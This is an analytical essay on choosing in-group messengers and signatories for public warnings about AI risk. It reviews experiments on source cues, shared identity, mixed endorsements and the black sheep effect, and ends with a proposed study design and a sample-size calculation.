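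His warning has kept coming up in Parliament. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, wrote in a parliamentary answer in November 2025 that misuse or loss of control of AI posed serious risks. A peer quoted McCallum again on 26 January, as recorded in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*. But other security chiefs may have different dangers in mind. Anne Keast-Butler, who runs the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, called AI "an unstoppable force" in a speech about hostile states, according to SecurityWeek's *UK Cyberspying Chief Calls AI ‘an Unstoppable Force’ and Warns About Russia*. A lawmaker who trusts her could conclude that Britain needs more powerful AI as soon as possible.

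### Washington, Brussels and Beijing

An American security chief may lack McCallum's advantage of seeming nonpartisan. The president chooses the heads of the CIA and the FBI, and voters' trust in the government to regulate AI already changes with the president's party. Democrats in Congress might discount a warning from a Trump appointee, as Republicans might have done under Biden. A career officer or a retired general might face less of this partisan distrust.

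According to lgonza's assessment, Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, was the only sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on AI extinction risk when ControlAI began its British campaign. Lieu has a computer science degree, which fits García Martínez's impression that background matters. ControlAI has since briefed 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 congressional offices over about nine months.

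In Congress, the first listener is often an aide. García Martínez quotes an American advocate whose contacts in 2025 included a district office director who wanted material explaining what a data centre is. Such an aide may care less about whether the visitor is one of "us" than about being able to explain the subject in ten minutes without embarrassing the boss.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the 2023 statement on extinction risk in her annual speech to the European Parliament that September. She was a politician passing on the scientists' warning to other politicians, as Fairfax later did in London. Members of that parliament sit by political group rather than by country, so a Spanish conservative might see a German Christian Democrat like her as in-group, while a German Green might see her as an outsider.

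In April 2025 China's top leader, Xi Jinping, also spoke of danger, telling a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, that AI brought risks and challenges never seen before, along with great opportunities. For a Chinese official, Xi's view is the party's view. If officials repeat it, that is weak evidence of whether they have been persuaded, and even weaker evidence of whether they would have listened to a scientist who said it first.

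## Can one messenger or one joint statement be in-group for several audiences at once?

The Ohio voter, the Georgia pastor, the member of parliament and the machine-learning researcher don't share a party, a church or an employer, but one warning could still reach each of them from someone they see as in-group in two ways. The speaker could appeal to a *superordinate identity*, a wider group such as "Americans" or "humans" that includes otherwise opposed groups. Or campaigners could collect signatures from people so varied that each listener finds a familiar name.

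### Turning "them" into "we"

Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio developed the common in-group identity model in the late 1980s and 1990s to explain how prejudice can decrease. They assumed that people favour members of their own group, so people who come to see former outsiders as part of that group should favour them too.

In a 1989 experiment, Gaertner, Dovidio and two colleagues formed groups of three and then brought pairs of groups together. When the six people came to see themselves as one group, they liked the former outsiders more, which reduced their bias toward their original group. Seeing themselves as six separate individuals also reduced the bias, but mainly because they liked their old teammates less. Coxon might therefore do better with the voter by saying "we're all in this" than by asking him to forget about groups.

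A recent test suggests that it is easier to change whom people see as in-group than to change how they act. In *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst, 2026), 658 white, non-Latino Americans talked to a chatbot for five rounds. It argued that Latino immigrants were fellow Americans, that they were both Latino and American, or that they were a separate group. A control group talked to it about everyday technology. The first two arguments made people less inclined to see immigrants as separate and more willing to act on their behalf, but didn't reliably change their behaviour.

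### Do robots make people feel human?

Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020), in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, asked whether robots could do for humanity what a rival team does for a squabbling dressing room. A Christian and a Muslim may seem very different until someone puts a machine beside them. The first of their six studies surveyed 181 people, and those who were more anxious about robots tended to be somewhat less prejudiced against other human groups. The other five were experiments:

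| People | What brought robots to mind | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 323 | An article saying robots are taking jobs (the control article called this a fad) | Out of four groups, refused 0.38 on average as neighbours, against 0.59 |
| 599 | Rating a humanoid robot, as well as human groups, as a boss, doctor or child's spouse | Rated the human groups 7.7 points higher on a 100-point scale |
| 729 | Robots among the members of an imaginary community who were due bonuses | Gave Black members $1.29 less than White members, against $4.67 less |
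| 583 | Writing about the robot workforce (controls wrote about breakfast or a time they were anxious) | Put one more of 12 groups in a box with themselves, but were no less prejudiced |
| 607 | A prompt about robots marrying people and running for office | Felt closer to humanity and rated out-groups 5.2 points higher |

The average effect was small, about 0.26 standard deviations, and nobody seems to have published a direct replication. Some results also have simpler explanations. Someone who has just pictured a robot marrying their daughter may be more accepting of any human son-in-law without feeling closer to humanity. The last prompt asked people to consider how they might feel about other humans if robots spread, which is close to a leading question. The fourth experiment found no effect on prejudice, and Jackson and colleagues suspect that its sorting task distracted people or that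 the result was a fluke.

In Jackson and colleagues' data from 37 countries, however, explicit prejudice grew more in the countries that had automated fastest, partly because unemployment rose there. The Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?* similarly describes competition for jobs straining relations between native-born workers and immigrants. Jackson and colleagues suggest that robots unite people who see them as a separate group, whereas people see something like a supermarket's self-checkout only as a more efficient way to replace workers.

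Most people know AI as a chat window, which is more like the self-checkout. A warning that AI could escape control might change how they see it, because it describes AI as something with aims of its own. Joe Allen does the same more crudely when he talks of "algorithmic immigrants". But all six studies measured how people felt about other humans or how much they paid them, and none included a speaker, so the voter could feel warmly towards all humans and still think Coxon was wrong.

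### Americans before partisans

The evidence for national identity is better. In *Americans, Not Partisans* (2018), Levendusky had people read an article about the country's strengths and explain why they were proud to be American. This made partisans friendlier to each other than a control group that read something apolitical. Later work supports this finding, unlike his Fourth of July one. In 2024 Jan Voelkel, Robb Willer and colleagues tested 25 brief interventions against partisan hostility on 32,059 Americans. Almost all of them reduced it, and appeals to identities that cross party lines were among the most effective.

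In an interview in *Can American identity reduce partisan animosity?* (Grossmann, 2024), Levendusky says he doesn't think it is enough to remind people that they share an American identity. He thinks they also need to get to know members of the other party and make friends with them. The label "American" can also divide people. Among those who think a true American must be born in the country, speak English and be Christian, a stronger national identity goes with colder feelings towards the other party.

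The greater difficulty with appealing to American identity in a warning about AI is that it brings a rival country to mind. People are most likely to think of themselves as American when they compare the US with another country, and in AI policy that country is usually China, as it was in the Treasury's reply to the AI leaders. A campaigner who opens with national pride may get Republicans and Democrats to agree that the US should win the AI race. Bengio, as a Canadian, can't speak as a fellow American at all.

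### A group too wide to care about

The label "humans" avoids the problem of China, but the group may be too wide to mean much to anybody. In 1991 Marilynn Brewer proposed optimal distinctiveness theory, which argues that people want both to belong and to be different, so they are most satisfied with groups that are large enough to give them company but still exclude somebody. In 2001 Geoffrey Leonardelli and Brewer sorted people into arbitrary groups, and those who thought they were in the smaller group were more satisfied with it. On this view, the Georgia pastor will identify far more strongly as a Baptist than as a human.

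Emphasizing a broad shared identity can backfire. In a 2000 study, Matthew Hornsey and Michael Hogg had some humanities and science students think of themselves only as members of their university. These students showed more bias against the other faculty than students who thought about both their faculty and their university. They may have wanted to assert the difference between faculties that the researchers had played down.

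The usual answer is that a messenger can keep both identities. Gaertner and Dovidio's later work allows for a *dual identity*, such as Latino and American, which minority groups tend to prefer because they don't have to give up either one. A Baptist who warns about AI can easily speak as both a Baptist and a fellow human being, since his church already teaches that every human being bears the image of God. A researcher might say that he is speaking as an engineer and as a father.

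AI may also weaken Brewer's objection, because "humans" becomes a distinctive group once something else can talk, work and make plans. The robot studies give this idea only modest support. A listener also wouldn't need a lifelong attachment to humanity, as long as he thinks of himself as a human being while he hears the warning.

People may still disagree about what a human being is. Psychologists call one version of this in-group projection, the tendency to treat one's own group as the model for the wider one. A pastor may think the soul makes us human, a union organiser may think work does, and each may find the other's idea a little odd.

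*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* is one attempt to write down a shared idea. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, released it in March 2026. The institute's announcement, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), lists supporters from the American Federation of Teachers to the Congress of Christian Leaders. The declaration's 33 principles include a ban on legal personhood for AI. In the institute's polling, 83% of Americans agreed that "Humanity must remain in control of AI".

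The drafters had a common opponent in the AI industry. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, describes about 90 people, from union representatives to Trump supporters, gathering in a New Orleans hotel without knowing who else was coming. Even the least popular position won the approval of 94% of them. The organisers had invited nobody from the AI industry because they thought companies tended to dominate such meetings. Leaving companies out probably made agreement easier, which fits the idea that people form a group when they differ less from each other than from some outsider. The poll asked about the principles, not the signatories, so it doesn't show whether the mix of names persuaded anyone.

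### Three lists of names

Three joint statements on AI drew on very different people.

| | May 2023 | October 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser | Center for AI Safety | Future of Life Institute | Center for AI Safety |
| What signatories endorse | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | A ban on developing superintelligence until it has broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Anthropic is "not a safe AI company", and people must reject its attempt to amass power |
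| Typical signatories | AI scientists and company heads | AI scientists, politicians, broadcasters, clergy and actors | Safety campaigners, accelerationists, mathematicians, lawyers and novelists |
| Anthropic's leaders | Signed | Did not sign | Lead the company it criticises |

The 2023 list of signatories was mainly for people who respect AI scientists. Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* labels each signatory "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures", and 30 of the first 50 names are scientists. The other 20 include many heads of technology companies, the congressman Ted Lieu and the environmentalist Bill McKibben, but no clergy. The organisers' *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) says the signatories include the two most cited computer scientists and people who wrote the standard textbooks. Those books are probably on the machine-learning researcher's shelf but not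 the voter's.

By contrast, the 2025 list includes a signatory whom nearly any audience could count as in-group. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Steve Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck beside Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. The pastor could find two evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim. Catholics could find Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI, seven months before Pope Leo's encyclical. The member of parliament would find Stephen Fry and Prince Harry, though neither sits in parliament. More than 70,000 people eventually signed Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*.

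Signatories also gave their own reasons. Moore called building superintelligence dangerous and immoral, while the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that grooms children and sells advertisements. The statement makes one demand, and extinction appears only in the introduction, at the end of a list of worries that starts with people's economic obsolescence. This let people with quite different fears sign the same text, but a voter can learn little from a signature about whether the signer expects a catastrophe.

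No corporate leader at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed the October 2025 superintelligence statement, though 15 of their staff did, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025). The head of the Chinese company z.AI also signed. The heads of all three American companies had signed a 2023 statement that asked for no particular policy, but the 2025 statement called for a ban that would have stopped what they were trying to build.

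*The MisAnthropic Statement* appeared in November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, and had over 1,000 signatories within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signatories include Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, who wants AI development to stop, and Guillaume Verdon, better known online as Beff Jezos, who wants it to speed up. Steven Pinker, a psychologist who has long dismissed fears of an AI takeover, also signed, as did Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects such a takeover to kill everyone.

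Each camp could find its own complaint in the text. It accuses Anthropic of weakening its safety pledges, which bothers the campaigners, and of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", which bothers the accelerationists. It mentions AI escaping human control only as something Anthropic warns about. A person could sign it while thinking the danger was nonsense and Anthropic was hypocritical for talking about it.

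The 2026 list is therefore good evidence that a shared opponent can bring rivals together, but poor evidence that those rivals share a fear. A voter who admires Pinker would learn from it that Pinker distrusts Anthropic, and might even become less worried about AI if he took the statement to mean that talk of danger was a marketing ploy.

### Does the wrong name drive people away?

A Republican who is pleased to see Bannon on the 2025 list will also see Susan Rice. If an out-group name repels as strongly as an in-group name attracts, adding both would have no net effect, and some evidence suggests that the out-group name has the stronger effect. *Polarizing Cues* (Nicholson 2012) tested endorsements from John McCain and Barack Obama in survey experiments during the 2008 presidential campaign. Endorsements from a party's own candidate didn't win over its supporters, but endorsements from the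 other party's candidate pushed them away. George W. Bush's endorsement left Republicans unmoved and pushed Democrats away.

Something similar happened during New Zealand's 2015–2016 referendums on changing the national flag, which the conservative prime minister favoured and the Labour Party opposed. *If They Say "Yes," We Say "No"* followed about 6,800 New Zealanders before and during the referendums. Supporters of the two parties moved apart on an issue that had not previously been partisan.

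Other experiments found no such repulsion. Hertz (2021) repeated a study by Anthony Fowler and William Howell in which people learned what minimum wage each party's leader wanted. People raised their preferred wage by 22 cents for every extra dollar a leader proposed, whether the leader was from their own party or the opposing one. Perhaps people unsure of the right wage take any politician's figure as a sensible starting point. In *A Political Spectrograph* (2025), telling people that "a Democrat" or "a Republican" had made a statement hardly changed how much they agreed with it.

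The last result fits Nicholson's better than it first appears to, because he found that politicians put people off more than party labels did. The word "Republican" doesn't bring a particular opponent to mind the way Bannon's name does. A campaigner worried about repelling Democrats should probably worry less about signatories who vote Republican than about famous ones whose job is to oppose Democrats.

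These experiments tested one endorser at a time, whereas a joint statement has many. The closest evidence on mixed endorsements comes from studies of energy and COVID-19 policy. In 2014 Toby Bolsen, James Druckman and Fay Lomax Cook told Americans about an energy law and varied who supported it. Party loyalty distorted people's judgment less when the law had backers and opponents in both parties, but simple agreement between the parties did not have this effect. In 2022 Alexandra Flores and colleagues asked 12,955 people in seven countries about policies to manage COVID-19. People on both left and right preferred a policy when their own politicians proposed it, but policies from bipartisan coalitions or nonpartisan experts had wider support.

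Both results give some support to assembling mixed lists. But the experts did as well as the coalitions without being varied, so a list of scientists might work nearly as well on a subject where people trust them. AI may not be such a subject, because Americans rate AI scientists coolly. No published experiment seems to have shown people an AI statement and varied who had signed it.

A disliked signatory might also damage the others' credibility. *Disagreement Spillovers* (2024) tested whether people who dislike a speaker's moral views, for example on abortion, then reject what the same speaker says about a trade agreement. They did, even when the speaker had no party, but not when the two messages came from different speakers. A Democrat's dislike of Bannon's other opinions may therefore count against Bannon's warning about AI but not against Hinton's. However, Bannon and Hinton signed the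 same statement, so a reader may treat them as one source.

Most people also never see the whole list. British lawmakers could look through ControlAI's signatories for colleagues they knew, but the public mostly learns of a statement from a news story that mentions a few names. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named two signatories in its headline, and a pastor who read only that wouldn't know that any evangelical had signed. The conservative organisation Turning Point USA began its list with two technology businessmen, Steve Wozniak and Richard Branson.

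## How much does a matching messenger add, and how would one test it?

If a Baptist deacon gave the Georgia pastor Coxon's warning word for word, any difference in the pastor's reaction would come from the change of messenger. Experiments that keep the words constant are the best guide to how much a messenger adds. Few exist, and none seems to have used a warning about AI catastrophe. In those on related subjects, the message usually affects people much more than the messenger does.

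### A scientist or a journalist

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), published by the IZA Institute of Labor Economics, reports one such experiment with 2,142 American adults. Some read that AI could cut the energy used in buildings, and others read that it could use as much electricity as Ireland. Each text cited either a scientific source or a news article, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The control group's average was 8.5, and the table shows how far each text shifted ratings from that average.

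| Source | Text about AI saving energy | Text about AI using energy |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist | +20.4 | −28.4 |
| News article | +20.7 | −30.4 |

Changing the source made a difference of about 2 points at most. It reliably affected only one of 14 outcomes: good news about AI made people keener on an AI-enabled fridge when it came from a scientist. With that many comparisons, one such result would probably occur by chance.

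Before reading anything, participants rated their trust in scientists at about 75 out of 100 and their trust in news media at about 48. Yet the two sources were almost equally persuasive, which is a reason to be wary of choosing messengers from a trust poll.

But the source was only a few words in a paragraph, and the news articles were reporting on research, so readers may have credited scientists either way. The experiment could also have missed a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between the two sources. Most importantly, neither source was obviously in-group or out-group for the participants. Brodeur and colleagues do cite a 2019 study in which four types of messenger, who differed in knowledge and trustworthiness, made no difference to households' heating choices.

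### Arguing against a person's own leader

In September 2021 Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand surveyed more than 5,000 Americans who had voted for Trump or Biden, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?*. Each person gave an opinion on five of 24 issues after seeing their leader's position, arguments against that position, both, or neither. For example, some Trump voters read that a Senate report had found that waterboarding rarely produced reliable intelligence, and some also learned that Trump supported waterboarding.

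Learning their leader's position moved people towards it. The arguments moved them away from it, by about the same amount whether or not they knew what it was. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, re-analysed the data and confirmed the results.

Suppose an argument about AI raises the Ohio voter's worry by half a point, and hearing that Trump isn't worried lowers it by half a point. The voter ends up where he started, but he did take in the argument. The result shows that people can be moved by an argument even when their leader disagrees with it, though the leader's view still affects them.

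Tappin and his colleagues varied what people knew about their leader but did not vary who made the argument against him. They also point out in MIT Sloan's *Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023) that the leaders' positions came without the talking points partisan media would normally supply. A Republican who hears Trump dismiss a warning about AI will probably also hear several reasons to dismiss it that evening.

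### The same speech in a president's voice

Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst (2023), in *Is it the Message or the Messenger?*, did vary the speaker. During the 2020 election campaign, they played recordings of excerpts from real speeches about immigration by Barack Obama and Donald Trump to more than 13,000 Republicans and Democrats. They used one excerpt favourable to immigrants and one hostile excerpt from each man. Some people heard the president himself, and others heard an actor read the same words.

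The presidents' recordings moved beliefs by about 2 to 8% in the direction of the speech, and in nearly every case the actor's version accounted for most of that shift. The president's own voice added something only when he told his own party the opposite of what it expected, as when Republicans heard Trump speak well of immigrants. His voice then accounted for 44 to 60% of the shift in beliefs.

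Afrouzi and colleagues also played speeches in which each president pardoned a Thanksgiving turkey. These had no effect on views about immigration, so merely hearing from a party leader didn't change people's minds.

Eurac Research's *Same words, different voice* describes a smaller Italian test with a similar result. Its 521 participants read favourable statements about migration made by two right-wing figures known for opposing immigration. Right-leaning readers agreed with the statements slightly more when they saw the speakers' names.

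An insider seems to add most when he says something his side doesn't expect from him. Joe Lonsdale, the investor who defended AI in Dallas, might move more Republicans by warning about AI than Joe Allen does, because people already expect a warning from Allen. But a state senator or a children's doctor would probably add less than the presidents did, because presidents are the most famous party figures.

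### A chatbot from the other party

The best evidence that source cues matter is DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. In December 2025 and January 2026, 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic misconceptions, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, discussed it with ChatGPT over three rounds. The model had instructions to persuade them of the view most economists hold, without making anything up.

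Beforehand, a computer assigned each person to one of four conditions. One group read nothing, and another read that AI systems can be biased, with no mention of a direction. A third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The fourth read the same claim and facts about Sam Altman's politics, and saw a photograph of him with Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi.

| What people read first | Average fall in agreement with the misconception (0 to 4 scale) | Persuasion lost |
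|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 | |
| Training data favours the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, plus Altman's politics | 0.86 | 28% |

The true loss for the fourth group is probably between 16% and 40%. The share who completely reversed their view fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. The general warning about bias had practically no effect, so the label caused the loss by linking ChatGPT to the other party, not by raising doubts about AI. People in the fourth group also stayed engaged, writing more and arguing more.

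DiGiuseppe and Robison told these participants only true things. They told Republicans that Altman had once compared Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Biden, and told Democrats that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. An opponent could therefore use facts alone to make the same AI executive an outsider to either party.

A chatbot is an imperfect stand-in for a human speaker. It tailors its replies, so people who argued more also got different arguments, whereas a speech is the same for everyone. It also has no career to lose by speaking out, and people don't see it as a voter. However, Boissin and colleagues reported in 2025 that conversations with a model reduced belief in conspiracies even when people thought they were talking to a human, so the arguments may work much the same way whether they come from a chatbot or a person.

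The larger problem is that nobody in the experiment heard that ChatGPT favoured their own party. The 28% is the loss from using a messenger on the opposing side instead of one whose side is unstated, so it is little evidence of how much a messenger on the audience's own side would gain.

### When the insider becomes a black sheep

Choosing a messenger from the listener's own group can also backfire. In 1988 José Marques, Vincent Yzerbyt and Jacques-Philippe Leyens reported what they called the *black sheep effect*: Belgian students preferred a likeable Belgian student to a likeable North African one, but judged an unlikeable Belgian more harshly than an unlikeable North African. The usual explanation is that a bad member threatens the group's reputation, so the others criticize him to show that he doesn't represent them. If the Ohio voter thinks no real Republican would call for a halt to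 AI, a Republican senator who does might annoy him more than a Democrat would.

Bettencourt and colleagues (2015) pooled 536 comparisons from 136 studies in *Explaining Extremity in Evaluation of Group Members*. When an otherwise neutral act broke the group's norms, people rated an insider 0.72 standard deviations lower than an outsider who did the same. When the act fitted the norms, they rated the insider 0.20 higher.

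Newer experiments cast doubt on the size of the penalty. Bonetto, Carsel and colleagues (2023), in *Group Membership and Deviance Punishment*, ran six studies in France and the United States with a total of 1,132 people and found a difference of −0.01. They note that some early studies were very small, including one with 37 people across four groups, and small studies tend to exaggerate effects. The rule-breakers in their studies were basketball fans who started a brawl, a homophobe and a know-all, who are not much like a senator with an unpopular opinion. They also tested only whether people punish deviant insiders more, not whether people also give good insiders extra credit. The average penalty is probably much smaller than 0.7, though it may still be large in groups with strong views on the subject.

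For AI, a lot depends on whether the group has a norm that the messenger could break. Baptists have no norm against warning that AI could cause extinction, but a Republican who calls for strict regulation comes closer to breaking a party norm. These studies also measured how much people liked the rule-breaker, not whether they believed him. Trump gained influence over Republicans by departing from the party line on immigration, but party leaders may be freer to do this than ordinary members.

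A campaigner can easily misjudge whether a group still sees someone as an insider. In *Redefining Loyalty*, Republican defectors rated themselves more loyal than other Republicans rated them, and Democrats also saw the defectors as more Republican than other Republicans did. A secular campaigner might similarly overestimate how much Southern Baptists still see Russell Moore as one of their own.

### When the messenger gives the issue a party

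A partisan messenger may persuade people in their own party but alienate those in the other. In *Do Immigrants' Partisan Preferences Influence Americans' Support for Immigration?*, McDowell and Steinberg (2025) told some Americans a week before the 2024 election that certain immigrant groups tended to favour Trump. Support for immigration fell among Democrats and rose among Republicans, though immigration policy had not changed.

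Immigration was already a party issue, whereas Republicans and Democrats still largely agree about the danger of losing control of AI. If Josh Hawley became the best-known person warning about AI, some Republicans might take the warnings more seriously, but some Democrats might start to see the subject as his. A campaign could lose cross-party agreement and find it very hard to rebuild. The risk is smaller with doctors and pastors, since their listeners often don't know how they vote.

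Explaining the proposal may also help. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) reports an experiment in which people relied less on party cues when they had clear information about a policy. Encouraging them to think harder made no measurable difference.

### When listeners compare notes

Suppose the Ohio voter sees an advertisement in which a sheriff warns about AI, and his sister-in-law, a Democrat, sees one from the same campaign with a nurse. If they compare the ads at Thanksgiving and the sheriff talks about China while the nurse talks about wages, they may decide that the campaign tells people whatever they want to hear.

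It's unclear how often people notice this or how much they mind, because nobody seems to have tested it with AI warnings. The closest evidence is indirect. People who learned about Altman's politics argued more with his product. If a journalist revealed that Defending Our Values belongs to the same network as Jobs and Democracy, people might react similarly to both.

### Is it fair to choose a messenger by identity?

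Even if nobody notices the matching, some people will object that it is manipulative. A campaigner who sends a Baptist to speak to Baptists is counting on them to accept claims they would question from a stranger. The method would work as well for a false claim as for a true one. It also treats the pastor as a member of a demographic, when he might have preferred to hear from the person who knows most about the subject.

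One reply is that a matching messenger can get people to listen without changing the message. If the sheriff and the nurse read out the same text, the voter and his sister-in-law get the same reasons and can check them in the same way. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, argues that treating all persuasion as manipulation denies the legitimacy of campaigning and belittles the voters it persuades.

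This reply works well when an insider makes people attend to the argument, which in Mackie's experiments happened only when the issue mattered to the group. Extinction from AI isn't a traditional Baptist concern, so the objection is strongest where a campaigner would most like to use a Baptist's standing. The campaigner should at least choose someone who already believes the warning and say who is paying.

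### Designing a proper test

Wang's trial varied the active identity but had no messenger, while Engagious changed the names and the script together. A proper test would vary both the active identity and the messenger. It could recruit parents who are also Republicans and use two messengers, a children's doctor and a retired Republican legislator.

A week before the experiment, the researchers would ask each person how strongly they identify as a parent and as a Republican, and how likely they think it is that people will lose control of AI. They would ask a week early because a question about being a parent can itself bring that identity to mind. On the day, a computer would assign each person to write for a few minutes about being a parent or a Republican. It would then separately assign them to read the same warning from either the doctor or the legislator.

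If matching works, the doctor should do better among people who have been thinking as parents, and the legislator among those who have been thinking as Republicans. Researchers call this an *interaction*, because the effect of the messenger depends on the identity. If the doctor does better by the same amount in both groups, people may prefer doctors for reasons unrelated to matching.

The warning must be identical for every messenger, including its length and layout. The messengers should be real people who agree with it, so that nobody is deceived. There should be several doctors and several legislators, because readers may respond to a single doctor's face rather than to the profession. Afrouzi and colleagues had only one president from each party, so they couldn't separate Trump's effect from that of Republican leaders in general. Another group should read the warning with no name attached,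 to show whether a matching messenger helps or a mismatched one hurts. A final group should read nothing about AI, to show what the warning does by itself.

Afterwards, the researchers should first ask readers how likely they now think it is that people will lose control of AI. They should then ask whether the messenger shares the reader's values, whether he is "one of us" and whether the reader trusts him. This order stops the questions about the messenger from influencing the answer about AI. Separate questions also help distinguish trust, group membership and belief, since a reader may enjoy the doctor's message without changing his mind. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, warn that improving people's opinion of a message doesn't necessarily change their attitudes.

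The researchers should also check that people noticed who was speaking. In the ChatGPT experiment, between 76% and 80% correctly remembered what they had read about bias, or that they had read nothing about it. The researchers should then ask everyone again a month later. Tappin and Hewitt note in *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment* that researchers know little about whether the influence of party cues outlasts the survey.

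Excluding careless participants can bias the comparison between groups. Brodeur and colleagues had planned to exclude anyone who couldn't name the two subjects of the study, but the text people had read affected how they answered that question. They loosened the rule because the original would have removed different kinds of people from different groups.

### How many people it would take

Sample size depends on *power*, the chance that an experiment will detect an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. To compare two groups whose averages differ by *d* standard deviations, each group needs about

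$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

people. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The 2 is there because both averages are uncertain. For a difference of 0.2 the formula gives about 400 people per group, and Brodeur and colleagues, who used specialist software, arrived at 394.

An interaction is a difference between two differences. The researchers calculate how much better the doctor does than the legislator among people thinking as parents, then subtract the same figure for people thinking as Republicans. The result combines the uncertainty of four averages instead of two, so each of the four groups, or *cells*, needs twice as many people, about 31/*d*².

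| Size of the interaction, in standard deviations | People per cell | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | about 200 | about 800 |
| 0.2 | about 785 | about 3,100 |
| 0.1 | about 3,100 | about 12,500 |

An interaction of 0.1 standard deviations is a reasonable size to plan for. The heavy-handed cue about ChatGPT changed people's answers by about 0.22, and swapping the scientist for the news article changed them by about 0.03. If the doctor changed answers by 0.1 more than the legislator among people thinking as parents, and the two had equal effects otherwise, the interaction would be 0.1. If the legislator also had a 0.1 advantage among people thinking as Republicans, the interaction would be 0.2, and researchers would need only a quarter of the sample. They can therefore use far fewer participants by choosing messengers whose advantage should reverse.

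Asking about belief beforehand also reduces the number of participants needed. If people's earlier and later answers correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the earlier ones roughly halves that number. Even without this adjustment, the full sample of 12,500 people would cost about $9,400 plus the platform's fees, at the 75 cents each that Brodeur and colleagues paid.

Even a well-funded experiment on US state legislators couldn't reach 12,500 participants, because there are only about 7,400 legislators. Researchers would have to expose each one to several messengers on several subjects, much as Zelizer briefed each member on several bills.

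### Why not ask an experienced campaigner?

A campaigner with a deadline may prefer to rely on experience. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) tested how reliable that experience is. They used 67,215 responses from about 23,000 people to measure how much each of 172 real campaign messages changed opinions on 21 issues, such as legalising marijuana and cancelling student debt. Then they asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict the results.

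Political practitioners and members of the public both did barely better than chance at predicting which messages would persuade people. Practitioners with long experience, or who considered themselves experts on an issue, did no better than other practitioners. The practitioners were the right people to ask, since 91% of them had worked directly on messages, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024). Members of the public overestimated the messages' effects, but once Broockman and colleagues adjusted for that, the practitioners had no meaningful advantage.

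Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, compared the predictions of 640 behavioural scientists with simple rules such as "interventions have no effect". The scientists consistently did no better than the rules, and often did worse. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, academics and practitioners predicted the effects of seven messages about masks more accurately than the public did, but all three groups overestimated the effects.

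There is no particular reason to expect practitioners to be better at choosing messengers than at predicting which messages work, which is what Broockman and colleagues tested. A campaigner rarely finds out what would have happened if someone else had delivered the same words, and he would need to know that to improve. García Martínez learned a lot from 140 meetings with British lawmakers, but she couldn't learn how the same lawmakers would have reacted to a bishop.

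Political campaigns already run the kind of experiment that would measure how much a matching messenger adds. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, analysed 146 advertising experiments that American campaigns had commissioned in 2018 and 2020. The experiments tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. Testing whether parents listen to a children's doctor about AI would take about a fortieth as many people.
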